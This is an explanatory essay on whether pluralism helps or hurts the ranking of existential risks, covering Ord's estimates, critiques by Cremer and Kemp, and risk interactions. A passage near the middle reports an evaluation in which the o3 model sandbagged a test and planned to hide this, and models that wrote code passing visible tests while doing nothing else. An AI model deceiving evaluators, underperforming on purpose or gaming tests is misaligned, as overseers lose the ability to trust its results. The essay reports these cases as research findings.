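# Whether Pluralism Strengthens or Dilutes the Ranking of Existential Risks

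## What does each side of the dispute claim?

Existential risk studies is a small academic field about events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Its researchers study nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and some less familiar threats. They try to work out how likely each one is, how it would unfold, and what governments or private donors could do about it. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, based on a search of a bibliographic database for documents using either of the field's two main terms.

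Because money and researchers are scarce, much of the research on existential risk compares threats to decide which is largest and which should come first. A common answer puts AI and engineered pandemics at the top. Since about 2021, some researchers have urged the field to become more pluralistic, which loosely means using more methods and making room for more moral views. They think this would improve the field's conclusions. Others worry that a field open to every approach would lose its ability to prioritize a few risks.

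### What the field ranks

An existential risk, in the narrow sense, is a risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, used it more widely, for the risk of any outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom listed four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It could stall or collapse and never reach maturity, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then come to ruin. In their 2021 critique of the field, *Democratising Risk*, the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp point out the odd consequence that a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress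 would count as an existential catastrophe.

The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which 18 researchers signed in 2023, lists several rivals to Bostrom's definition. One covers extinction, societal collapse and whatever accompanies them. Another covers the loss of a large part of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. A third treats threats to all of humanity as continuous with threats to the existence of particular communities or "worlds".

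The choice of definition affects any ranking. Suppose a famine kills half of all people and brings down most states, and the survivors rebuild over several centuries. This is an existential catastrophe if societal collapse is enough to qualify, but not under Bostrom's definition, because humanity's potential survives.

Both views count it as a global catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. A common threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population. Most definitions include the great disasters of the past, such as the Black Death. Existential risks are usually treated as a subset of global catastrophic risks, many of which are not existential.

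Prioritization means ranking risks, or ways of reducing them, to decide where money and effort go first. Under Bostrom's Maxipok principle, people who care equally about all generations should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. Even people who share that concern for the far future dispute the principle. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that many actions could change the long-term future without changing the odds of an existential catastrophe, and that Maxipok would be right only if likely futures fell into two sharply different classes of value.

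The outcome affects how a good deal of money is spent. Many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly, call AI the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the arguments for this view fail, poverty, global health and climate change become more attractive places to spend, relative to speculative threats.

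### Four things called pluralism

The word covers at least four proposals, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

Methodological pluralism is the use of several methods, models and kinds of evidence, with none treated as the standard for all. Gideon Futerman, who studies solar geoengineering, argued for it in a 2022 talk to effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with given resources and funds much of the field. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of that talk, describes a "simple" approach that identifies the most important hazards, estimates the chance of each and works on them more or less separately. The "complex" alternative looks at how failures spread through food, trade, finance and climate, often using scenarios without probabilities. Futerman wanted both, but admitted not knowing how to reconcile this with prioritization. The philosopher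 Toby Ord, whose own estimates rank AI as the largest risk, replied in the comments that having both was good, and that he preferred to start simple and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault.

In this debate, value pluralism means giving weight to several moral views about what makes a catastrophe bad. Some philosophers think the worst thing about extinction is the enormous number of lives that would never begin, while others think it is the suffering of the people alive when it happens. Philosophers also use the term for a stronger thesis, that there are several basic values with no common measure, but someone can give weight to many moral views without accepting that thesis.

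Demographic diversity is a separate issue. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the field's publications, and that around 75% of authors are men, judging by first names. In January 2023, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, published a statement expressing displeasure that two departures had left its own team without demographic diversity, according to its *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023).

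The last proposal is to disperse control of funding. Cremer and Kemp tallied the grants the foundation Open Philanthropy had made by December 2021: $196 million for potential risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. When one donor gives that much, its ranking of risks nearly becomes the field's ranking, regardless of what researchers think.

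Each of these kinds of pluralism can exist without the others. A department could use ten methods even if all its members were Oxford-trained men, and a team from ten countries could share a single method. A donor with one fixed ranking of risks could fund every known method but apply them all to the top-ranked risk.

A field can also be plural when all its members rank the risks. Suppose three donors with equal budgets each rank the same ten risks and give everything to their top choice. If their top choices are AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war respectively, the field's money is split equally among the three, even though no donor hedged. Baum and Barrett, who favour pluralism, have themselves proposed a way to compare risks. Their "integrated assessment" would put nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and the other global catastrophic risks into one study, to address overarching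 questions about the risk and the opportunities to reduce it.

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang responds to a similar worry, that pluralism gives no way to keep bad ideas out, by distinguishing the question of "how many places we should have at the table", which pluralism addresses, from the question of whom to invite. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), a paper about which scientific ideas deserve pursuit, takes up Chang's image and adds that pluralism applies only to ideas that clear a threshold of promise.

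A seminar can usually make room for another participant, but a donor with a fixed budget cannot fund an eleventh project without giving less to some of the first ten. So individual rankings can remain intact in a plural field even as funding across the field becomes less concentrated.

### From Bostrom's definitions to the 2023 statement

After his 2002 paper, Bostrom edited a 2008 volume with the astronomer Milan Ćirković that brought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" into wider use. Several institutes took up the subject, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (now closed), which Bostrom directed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to Jehn and colleagues, early work mostly assessed one large hazard at a time.

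The best-known challenge came in 2021 from Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres respectively. They critically labelled the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which they say combines total utilitarianism (the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it), transhumanism (there is value in humans becoming, or giving rise to, enhanced successors) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future matter most). They present this as an ideal type and acknowledge that particular authors hold only parts of it. They argue that few people share the outlook, yet it still shapes which risks researchers count and prioritise because it is built into the field's definitions. They want to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of desirable futures, widen the range of methods, and put policy recommendations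 through democratic deliberation. They grant that an unrepresentative view could still be correct, but object to relying on it exclusively while so much about morality and the world is uncertain.

In May 2023 Futerman, SJ Beard of CSER and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day workshop at Wytham Abbey in Oxfordshire. According to CSER's announcement, the programme ranged from how researchers produce evidence to the ethics of the subject and the social organisation of the field. Bostrom's own institute was a joint organiser, which counts against the view that outsiders were forcing their way into a closed discipline.

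The Center for AI Safety published a very different joint declaration the same month. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not rank the three risks, but it still sets priorities, because it gives governments and the public a short list to act on.

The workshop's statement came out on 15 August 2023, and Futerman (2023), its coordinator and principal author, posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. All 18 signatories had attended the workshop, but not all of them endorsed every line. The statement is good evidence of what a group of pluralists wanted, but not of what the field as a whole thought.

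### The statement's reasons and its admitted cost

The signatories argue that so little is known about many existential risks that several sets of starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, and that the prudent course is to "hedge our bets" across lines of inquiry. They acknowledge deep disagreements among themselves about how much probability forecasts matter, whether worries about tipping points count as evidence, how far to trust the personal estimates of a few decision-makers, and whether anyone can separate existential from global catastrophic risks. Each of these questions affects the ranking, so two careful people could agree on the facts and still rank the risks differently. The argument for hedging depends on the premise that no approach has much better support than the others. Someone who thinks the case for putting AI first is already strong will probably reject that premise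 and see hedging as a waste.

The signatories also argue that disagreement can be productive. People who argue across schools of thought may arrive at ideas that none would have reached alone, though the signatories do not expect them to converge on a single truth. They warn that settling on one course of action may be imprudent. Futerman later gave an example on the forum, saying that if researchers on geoengineering and on AI had been talking to one another, somebody would have explored a pause in AI development much sooner. This is a guess, but it illustrates the kind of benefit the signatories have in mind.

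The argument from coalitions is more practical. Reducing existential risk is largely political work, and different risks may have similar political causes. People who disagree about why a measure is good can still back it together, which the signatories call an "incompletely theorised agreement", a term borrowed from law. Arthur (2023), in *Convergence on Existential Risk Policy*, similarly asks where techno-utopians and what Arthur labels the "Shorter-term Pluralist Approach" might support the same policies. Such coalitions can form without a common ranking if a measure appears high enough on several lists.

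The remaining reason is moral uncertainty, or not knowing which moral view is right. The signatories all have some doubt about which ethical theory is best, and many think nobody can settle the question. Any response to existential risk depends on views about which outcomes are good or bad, so they want a variety of those views represented, and many think justice requires it.

These reasons support the four proposals unevenly. Sparse evidence is a reason to use many methods, and moral uncertainty is a reason to consider many values. The signatories also call for greater geographic, gender, racial and socio-economic diversity, and for spreading the power to support research beyond "a few actors and funders", on the ground that no single individual can embody the range of views they consider necessary. These last two proposals also assume that a wider membership, or more people controlling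 funding, would bring different methods and values. This is a plausible claim about how people behave, but the statement contains no test of it. Forum readers complained that the whole document was vague, and Futerman agreed that the vagueness was necessary to get such a varied group to sign.

The signatories are unusually direct about the drawbacks of building such a community. They say it would take time, money and energy, and the most influential people would have to give up some of their influence. There would also be more conflict, and the field would be less able to "rapidly converge on a set of similar viewpoints, including around prioritisation". They think these drawbacks are worth accepting for the sake of the field's "epistemic and ethical health", but they don't estimate how much slower agreement would be or how many mistakes the delay would prevent. They concede less than it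 may seem, because the field could still agree on a ranking eventually, and individual researchers could make firm rankings in the meantime.

### Milder statements and overlapping camps

GCRI has issued its own pluralism statement, which is less demanding and makes points that someone who ranks risks professionally could accept. GCRI expects a variety of views on such an important issue, considers a range of them useful for understanding the risk and the options for reducing it, and supports a pluralistic field. It adds that many types of pluralism "can be valuable".

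On 11 March 2024, CSER (2024) published "Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival", with 27 signatories. They recall earlier experts who predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions, or who warned that humanity was "degenerating", and whose campaigns did great harm to people they judged unfit to make their own reproductive choices. The signatories therefore demand openness about evidence and reasoning. They say that scientific methods and peer review should be used to identify and measure threats, and that everyone should have a say in how society responds. They add that concern for longer-term threats must not mean neglecting present injustice.

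Toby Ord and Luke Kemp both signed the principles. So did Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who co-founded CSER, and three signatories of the 2023 statement: Beard, Paul Edwards and Paul Ingram. The camps therefore overlap, although a shared signature is limited evidence of agreement. The principles contain no ranking of risks and no objection to making one. They include a call for researchers to be "thoughtful and discriminating" in judging future dangers, which Ord could read as a description of prioritization and Kemp as a warning about how people practise it.

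### Strengthens or dilutes

Supporters of pluralism argue that it makes the field's ranking of risks more reliable, because a conclusion that holds up under several methods and sets of assumptions is less likely to rest on one shared mistake. They also argue that it makes the field's advice more legitimate, because advice about everyone's survival has a stronger claim to be followed if it takes account of what people outside a small group of researchers and donors value.

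The claim that pluralism dilutes the ranking also has two parts. The first is that a plural field would produce fewer rankings, because its members would agree on fewer comparisons, take longer to agree, or agree only on statements too general to guide a choice. The second is that it would spread money and researchers over more risks and approaches, leaving less for the largest threats, which are AI and engineered pandemics if the usual ranking is right.

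All four claims are logically compatible. A field might issue fewer but better-grounded rankings, with wider public support, while spending less on the top risks. The two sides contradict each other only on whether the gain in reliability and legitimacy is worth the loss of speed and focus. The answer depends on how likely the present ranking is to be wrong and how much harm a delay would do if it is right.

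## Why do some researchers put AI and engineered pandemics first?

Researchers who put AI and engineered pandemics first usually rely on a single-scale ranking, which orders all risks by one quantity. That quantity is normally the probability that a hazard will cause an existential catastrophe this century. A hazard is the event or process that does the harm, such as a pathogen or an AI system. In the best-known ranking of this kind, Toby Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, and engineered pandemics about thirty times as likely.

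### From probabilities to priorities

Making such a list starts with choosing an outcome and a time period. Bostrom's Maxipok rule points to existential catastrophe as the outcome. Someone who instead ranked risks by their chance of killing 10% of humanity would get a different list, probably with nuclear war much higher.

The next step is to estimate how likely each hazard is to cause that outcome, which often takes two numbers. Suppose nuclear war has a 10% chance of bringing down civilization this century, and there is a 10% chance that humanity would never recover from such a collapse. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 1%. Two people who agree on the chance of collapse can still differ tenfold in their estimates of existential risk if one is more hopeful about recovery.

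A large risk is not automatically a good place to spend money. There may be little anyone can do about it, or plenty of people may be working on it already. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* allows for this by asking how much good an extra dollar or an extra year of work would do. The organisation, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, multiplies three factors to get the answer:

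- Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Solvability, which many people call tractability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
- Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem already receives. One more dollar is a large proportional increase in a tiny field and a negligible one in a crowded field.

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean a tenfold difference, which lets people add the scores instead of multiplying. Eliminating a 10% risk scores 16 for scale and eliminating a 0.1% risk scores 12, a hundredfold difference. If the smaller risk gets a tenth as much money, and doubling the effort would solve ten times as large a share of it, it gains two points for each advantage and the two risks score the same overall.

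In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Thomas Kwa (2022) argues that tractability alone will rarely cancel a lead that large. Kwa assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, typically 10%. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and few problems that easy are also large and neglected.

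Kwa allows for exceptions, including problems that nobody has a plan for tackling. One reader asked whether AI, the risk at the top of the list, might be one of them, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, had said it saw no promising approach to the core problem.

### Ord's numbers and how they have moved

Ord's estimates, published in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, are personal best guesses about the following hundred years. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he restated the main figures and described how each risk had changed. The range for natural hazards comes from Cremer and Kemp, who cite Ord.

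| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years (2020) | Ord's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed, no clear direction |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed, no clear direction |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Natural hazards | 0 to 1 in 2,000 | Not discussed |

The estimate for natural hazards has the firmest basis, because humans have lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for about 2,000 centuries. If these hazards had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, the odds of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 2,000 per century, the odds would be about 37%, so our survival would be unsurprising. Cremer and Kemp note that this reasoning assumes people today are exactly as vulnerable as people in the Stone Age. Advanced AI and engineered pathogens have no comparable track record.

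Ord did not update his estimates in 2024, saying that they were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. Climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was also due to lapse, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it.

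For AI, Ord weighed a worsening race between companies against better governance. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a November 2025 podcast interview, he still thought AI posed the most risk, especially this decade, but would not guess what the biggest risk would be in seventy years.

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, which explains much of the appeal of concentrating on AI. If his AI figure is ten times too high, the true figure is 1 in 100, still ten times the nuclear figure. If instead the nuclear figure is ten times too low, the gap is also tenfold. The two risks would be equal only if he had made both errors. A donor who thinks the estimates are roughly right can therefore act on them without precise numbers.

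The order at the top is much less secure. Ord warned in the caption to the 2020 table that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and his estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought even a threefold margin of error was surprisingly confident, and suspected that the estimates might still be uncertain by orders of magnitude after years of study.

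MichaelA also pointed to some less famous rows in the table. Ord gave 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks of human origin, tying them with engineered pandemics for second place, and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. MichaelA took the estimate for unforeseen risks as a possible reason to favour broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. A strict ranking by probability can therefore support broad work that a pluralist would also like.

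A ranking also depends on how its author groups the risks. MichaelA could not tell whether "unaligned AI" meant only a system that seizes power, or also catastrophic mistakes, misuse by a power-hungry group, and AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. If the 1 in 10 estimate covered five separate, equally likely dangers, each would be 1 in 50, and engineered pandemics would rank first. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

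Ranking can also magnify errors. Suppose twenty hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000. Researchers estimate ten of them fairly accurately, but their estimates for the other ten are up to a hundred times too high or too low. The hazard ranked first will almost certainly be a poorly understood one whose risk was overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) uses a simple simulation to see how much it could distort a ranking of existential threats. The estimate for the top threat was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000, though titotal considers that number highly uncertain. A correction that large would cut Ord's figure for AI to 1 in 500,000.

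The size of the effect depends on the size of the errors, which the modeller has to assume. The standard remedy is to start from a cautious guess and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. 80,000 Hours does this when judging ways of solving a problem. With a hazard that has never occurred, people disagree about the starting guess, so they also disagree about how far to lower the 1 in 10 estimate.

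### The argument that nothing is neutral about AI

Some longtermists have a second argument for putting AI first, which relies less on comparing extinction risks. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Amber Dawn, 2022) claims that there is no "AI neutral" scenario. People who care about the far future want humanity to survive, and they want whatever they value, such as knowledge or happy lives, to grow as early and as fast as possible. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would affect both, because it might kill everyone or, if it shared human aims, greatly speed up that growth.

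Advanced AI would also change every other risk. Campos thought a well-aligned AI would most likely remove the remaining dangers, while a hostile one would leave nobody to benefit from earlier work on pandemics or climate.

The post rejects a "portfolio approach", in which people spread their effort across causes because they are unsure which matters most. It accepts this approach for causes of similar importance, but argues that no other cause has stakes as large as AI's, and that AI would stay well ahead even with diminishing returns. When a reader asked what share of longtermists should work on AI, Campos said at least 95%, setting personal preferences aside. The post counts fundraising, politics and even writing plausible fiction about AI as AI work, so this figure is less drastic than it sounds.

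In the replies to simeon_c and Amber Dawn, a reader called jooke made probably the most damaging objection, that showing AI could radically change a problem does not show that working on AI is the best way to tackle it. The weather affects every farm, but farmers work on seed and drainage because they can change those. Campos answered that people could, to a first approximation, measure their effect on any cause by their effect on AI, but jooke was questioning that very claim.

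Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, agreed that AI would largely determine the value of the future, but thought that someone well suited to nuclear policy might still reduce existential risk more by working on that. A nuclear war or a pandemic would also affect when and how people built advanced AI. Matt Sharp gave the example of a nuclear-armed state attacking a rival that was about to deploy advanced AI. If everything affects how AI turns out, nuclear policy does too, and the argument for putting AI first is somewhat less useful for deciding what to work on.

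Futerman, who also replied to the post, objected mainly to its certainty. The post covered scale at length but tractability very little, and a figure like 95% requires many assumptions to hold at once. Five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely, for example, have only a 33% chance of all being true. Campos replied that a large enough difference in expected value would outweigh such doubts.

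The objection that machine intelligence might peak close to the human level now looks weaker than it once did. A commenter called MathiasKB raised it, and in 2024 Ord also thought language models might level off near that point because they learn from human writing. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord later described how reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful answers, was helping models to "push through the human barrier" in coding and mathematics.

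### Does the best story win?

Cremer and Kemp suspected in 2021 that researchers were putting AI first because people could tell a seemingly more complete story about speculative risks than about well-studied ones. They warned that researchers looking for one hazard that kills everybody would "end up writing science fiction". To count as a direct existential risk, a hazard needs some mechanism that could kill everyone, and describing one takes imagination. Climate scientists have a great deal of data, which limits what anyone can plausibly say about warming. A writer describing an AI system that does not yet exist has far more freedom and can take the story all the way to extinction, and no one can rule out the last step.

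In the debate over the AI-neutral argument, for example, Shlomi said that nuclear war or a bioweapon could cause extinction, and Campos asked for "a story with probabilities" of how it would happen. Futerman, citing Cremer and Kemp, objected that this favours simple risks over complex ones. Ben Stewart added that a detailed story about a bioweapon would probably contain dangerous information. Comparing risks by their stories therefore puts engineered pandemics at a disadvantage, because the people who know the most convincing stories have good reason not to share them.

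Ord's estimates may show the same bias. Ord said he didn't rate the risk from nuclear war higher partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. No one has demonstrated such a pathway for AI either, but Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher.

Researchers have reasonable grounds for treating these risks differently. Campos argued that a disaster which kills 99% of people still leaves more than 70 million survivors, who are adaptable and spread around the world, and that only an agent deliberately pursuing them could kill them all. Unlike nuclear winter, a hostile AI could be such an agent. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord noted that people had feared for about 38 years that nuclear weapons could end humanity when scientists first proposed nuclear winter as a way it might happen. He does not think they were foolish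 to worry without a known mechanism. The lack of a proven route to extinction is weak evidence of safety when a technology is new and very powerful.

The evidence about AI has also changed since 2021. Ord had conceded in *The Precipice* that the case for risk from AI was more speculative than the case for any other major risk in the book, a line that Cremer and Kemp quoted. Asked about this in 2025, he said the case was "certainly less speculative now" and described tests of OpenAI's o3 model, which Apollo Research, a group that checks AI models for deception, had run with OpenAI. The testers could read the model's normally hidden reasoning, which often included guesses that it was being tested and plans for what the testers needed to hear. In one test, o3 had information that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at a certain task. It deliberately did badly and reasoned that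 it should hide this.

Ord had been more hopeful in the 2024 talk, saying that the older threat scenario, in which an agent outmanoeuvres humans in pursuit of a goal, did not directly apply to language models, which were not inherently agents. By late 2025 Ord thought that reinforcement learning had made them more like agents again. Some models that could see the tests for a program they were writing produced code that passed those tests and did nothing else.

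These findings make part of the 2021 criticism out of date. Cremer and Kemp could fairly say then that the AI scenarios depended on assumptions about a system nobody had built. Developers have now built systems that sometimes deceive their evaluators to get a result, which is an early step in Ord and Bostrom's scenarios. The o3 test is limited evidence, because the testers gave the model a reason to underperform, and deliberately doing badly on a test is far from taking power.

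A related complaint is now weaker, at least against Ord. Cremer and Kemp objected that Ord ranked AI first and then recommended research on making it safe, when the obvious response was to slow or stop it. In the 2025 interview, Ord said he wanted the leading American companies to be open to inspection, and he favoured a deal with China under which nobody would build superintelligence, or at least not soon.

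The later steps in this scenario remain untested. For AI to cause extinction, a system would have to pursue a harmful goal over a long period, gain enough power to resist the people trying to stop it, and then kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Evidence of deception makes the first step more plausible, but it doesn't establish how probable the whole sequence is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains why more historical data would not settle the question. Extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe current technology, and the worry is about systems that do not exist yet.

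Experts are still divided. Ord thinks the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement makes it hard to argue against taking the risk seriously, because so many leaders of the top AI companies signed it. He also says that some bright people in AI consider the danger overblown, and that their view deserves respect. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but argues that governments have to prioritise somehow and that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to help them. That criticism is a reason not to use the 1 in 10 estimate in setting policy, but a much weaker reason to ignore AI, since an unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high.

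The early steps have better support for engineered pandemics than for AI. Pandemics already happen, and Ord says pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise. Some scientists still make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible to study them. Ord also expects language models to help less skilled people engineer and release new pathogens, unless developers remove that ability. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but as more people gain the ability, the chance that one of those few has it rises. Ord sees the help from AI as speeding up an existing trend rather than creating a new kind of risk, and does not estimate how much risk AI adds.

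Defences have also improved. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, and laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which might reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Campos cited this technology as one reason to think Ord had greatly overestimated the danger, and expected most of any extinction risk from pathogens to come after 2050. So people who put AI first do not always put engineered pandemics second. Much of the disagreement is about what would happen to the survivors. Campos thought humanity could rebuild from a very small population, while Futerman replied that being able to recover does not guarantee recovery, and that a later disaster could destroy a weakened world.

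## Can risks be ranked when they act through one another?

Suppose a pandemic kills most people and a war then kills the survivors. A list with one row for each hazard has no obvious place for this extinction. The person drawing up the list could count it under pandemics, war, both or neither, and each choice gives different totals. The choice matters much more if most existential risk comes from combinations of hazards rather than single ones, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

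### The simple and complex approaches

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman describes the simple approach as a search for a "kill mechanism", a chain of causes from one hazard to the end of humanity. Researchers use forecasts, thought experiments and small models to judge how likely each link is.

Ord took roughly this approach to climate change, as he explained in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In the models he had looked at, which went up to about 20 degrees of warming, substantial areas still seemed habitable. He knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or permanent collapse. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 came mainly from the chance of a mechanism nobody has thought of.

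Futerman thinks habitable land is a poor test. A society could fail long before its land becomes unlivable, because its food, trade, finance and government depend on one another. Researchers who take the complex approach therefore look for thresholds, beyond which a system shifts abruptly into a worse state, and for cascades, in which one failure sets off the next, as in the 2008 financial crisis. A fairly small shock can start a cascade, and small shocks are more common than large ones. Ord's book concentrates on supervolcanoes, for example, but Cremer and Kemp argue that a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it knocked out critical infrastructure.

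Researchers who take the complex approach also study vulnerability, meaning the features of a society that let a hazard do great harm. Futerman gives the example of a death from a peanut allergy, in which the peanut is the hazard and the allergy is the vulnerability. Removing either would prevent the death, but a ranking of hazards would include only the peanut.

Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that simple scenarios get more attention because they are easier to picture. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that an existential outcome could come from several processes that would each look too minor to study.

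Futerman admits that the simple and complex approaches differ less than they seem to. People who worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, fear crossing a threshold after which nobody can predict what will happen. That fear fits the complex approach at least as well as the simple one, so AI could stay at the top of the list under either.

Interactions between risks can also reduce harm. Futerman's research suggested that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would probably make the climate effects of a nuclear war slightly milder. The war could stop the geoengineering suddenly and cause temperatures to shoot up, an effect known as termination shock, but soot from the burning cities would cool the planet at the same time.

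### Direct risks and risk factors

Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a danger that acts through other dangers, raising the chance of an existential catastrophe without directly causing one. The standard example is war between great powers, which could speed up the development of dangerous weapons or leave the world too weak to survive a later disaster. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the total risk can be divided in ways other than by threat.

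Cremer and Kemp think nobody knows enough to separate direct risks from risk factors. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, and historians haven't settled whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's course. Cremer and Kemp suspect that people call a risk direct when they can tell a story in which it kills everyone within three or four steps. AI is usually called direct, although it could do harm in many ways, some surely less direct than others.

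Futerman makes the same point with a deliberately silly case. A nuclear war kills everyone except one person, who then trips over a rock and falls off a cliff. Was the direct risk the war or the rock? In a more realistic version, climate change is already damaging harvests when a deadly pandemic spreads through international trade and governments cut transport to contain it. The resulting famines cause a collapse that neither climate change nor the pandemic would have caused alone.

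Cremer and Kemp would ask how much something raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, and by what plausible routes, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. This is a better question, but part of the answer is still a quantity, and people can rank quantities. The criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the habit of putting direct risks ahead of risk factors than to ranking itself.

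### A worked example

Brennan (2019) points out in *Combination existential risks* that extinctions of other animals often have several causes. Several stresses may wear a population down together, or one event may allow an extinction that could not otherwise have happened. Sometimes two events are both necessary, which is the easiest case to calculate.

In an invented example, hazard A has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. A pandemic has a 10% chance of happening, but it causes a catastrophe only if food systems also fail. If food systems have a 10% chance of failing whether or not there is a pandemic, the chance of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

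Preventing the pandemic would remove that whole 1%, and so would keeping the food systems running. Each measure should be credited with removing 100% of the joint risk, so their shares add up to 200%. Hazard A still ranks first, because removing it would cut the risk by three percentage points.

But a pandemic would probably make food failure more likely, since farm workers and lorry drivers would fall ill and countries might close their borders. If food systems fail in 30% of pandemics, the joint risk is 3% and the pandemic ties with A. Above 30%, the pandemic ranks above A, although neither hazard has become more likely to occur. The table leaves out the small chance that both catastrophes happen.

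| Fall in total risk from removing: | Food fails in 10% of pandemics | Food fails in 30% | Food fails in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| The pandemic | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |
| The food failure | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |

So when risks interact, each no longer has its own share of the total, and their order can reverse but need not. In this example, it reverses only if a pandemic more than triples the chance of food failure. A similar threefold effect could swap AI and engineered pandemics in Ord's list, but it would be far too small to close the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war.

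The overall chances of a pandemic and of a food failure are not enough to determine the ranking. Each could be 10% while the chance of both happening in the same year was 4%, if food failures were concentrated in pandemic years. A researcher who multiplied the two figures would get 1% and wrongly rank A first.

The benefits of partial measures don't simply add up either. If the failures are independent, halving the chance of a pandemic cuts the joint risk from 1% to 0.5%, and halving the chance of food failure does the same. Doing both cuts it to 0.25%, a reduction of 0.75 percentage points instead of 1. The value of each project therefore depends on whether someone has already funded the other.

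The supposedly direct risk from AI has the same structure. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) describe their earlier fault tree for superintelligence, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a disaster to occur. Containment would have to fail, allowing the system to gain the capacity to take over. The system would also have to use that capacity harmfully, which would require that its designers had failed to give it safe goals and that nothing deterred it. Good containment or safe goals would each prevent the whole catastrophe, so each would get full credit, as with the pandemic and the food failure.

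### Does the extra complexity change anything?

In his comment on *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Ord accepted that the truth is as complex as the universe. He wanted to know whether a more complex model adds enough accuracy to justify being harder to use and understand, and more prone to overfitting, which means matching quirks in the data and so predicting badly. He also thought simple models produce insights that others can check quickly, while a complex model often just improves its user's intuitions. Where he couldn't see the benefit of complex models, he was happy to wait for their supporters to produce important results.

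The worked example suggests how a complex model could pass this test. It adds one number, the chance of food failure during a pandemic, and that number can change which risk ranks first. A diagram with hundreds of arrows and no estimate of their strength would be more realistic in some ways, but it would not help anyone choose between A and the pandemic.

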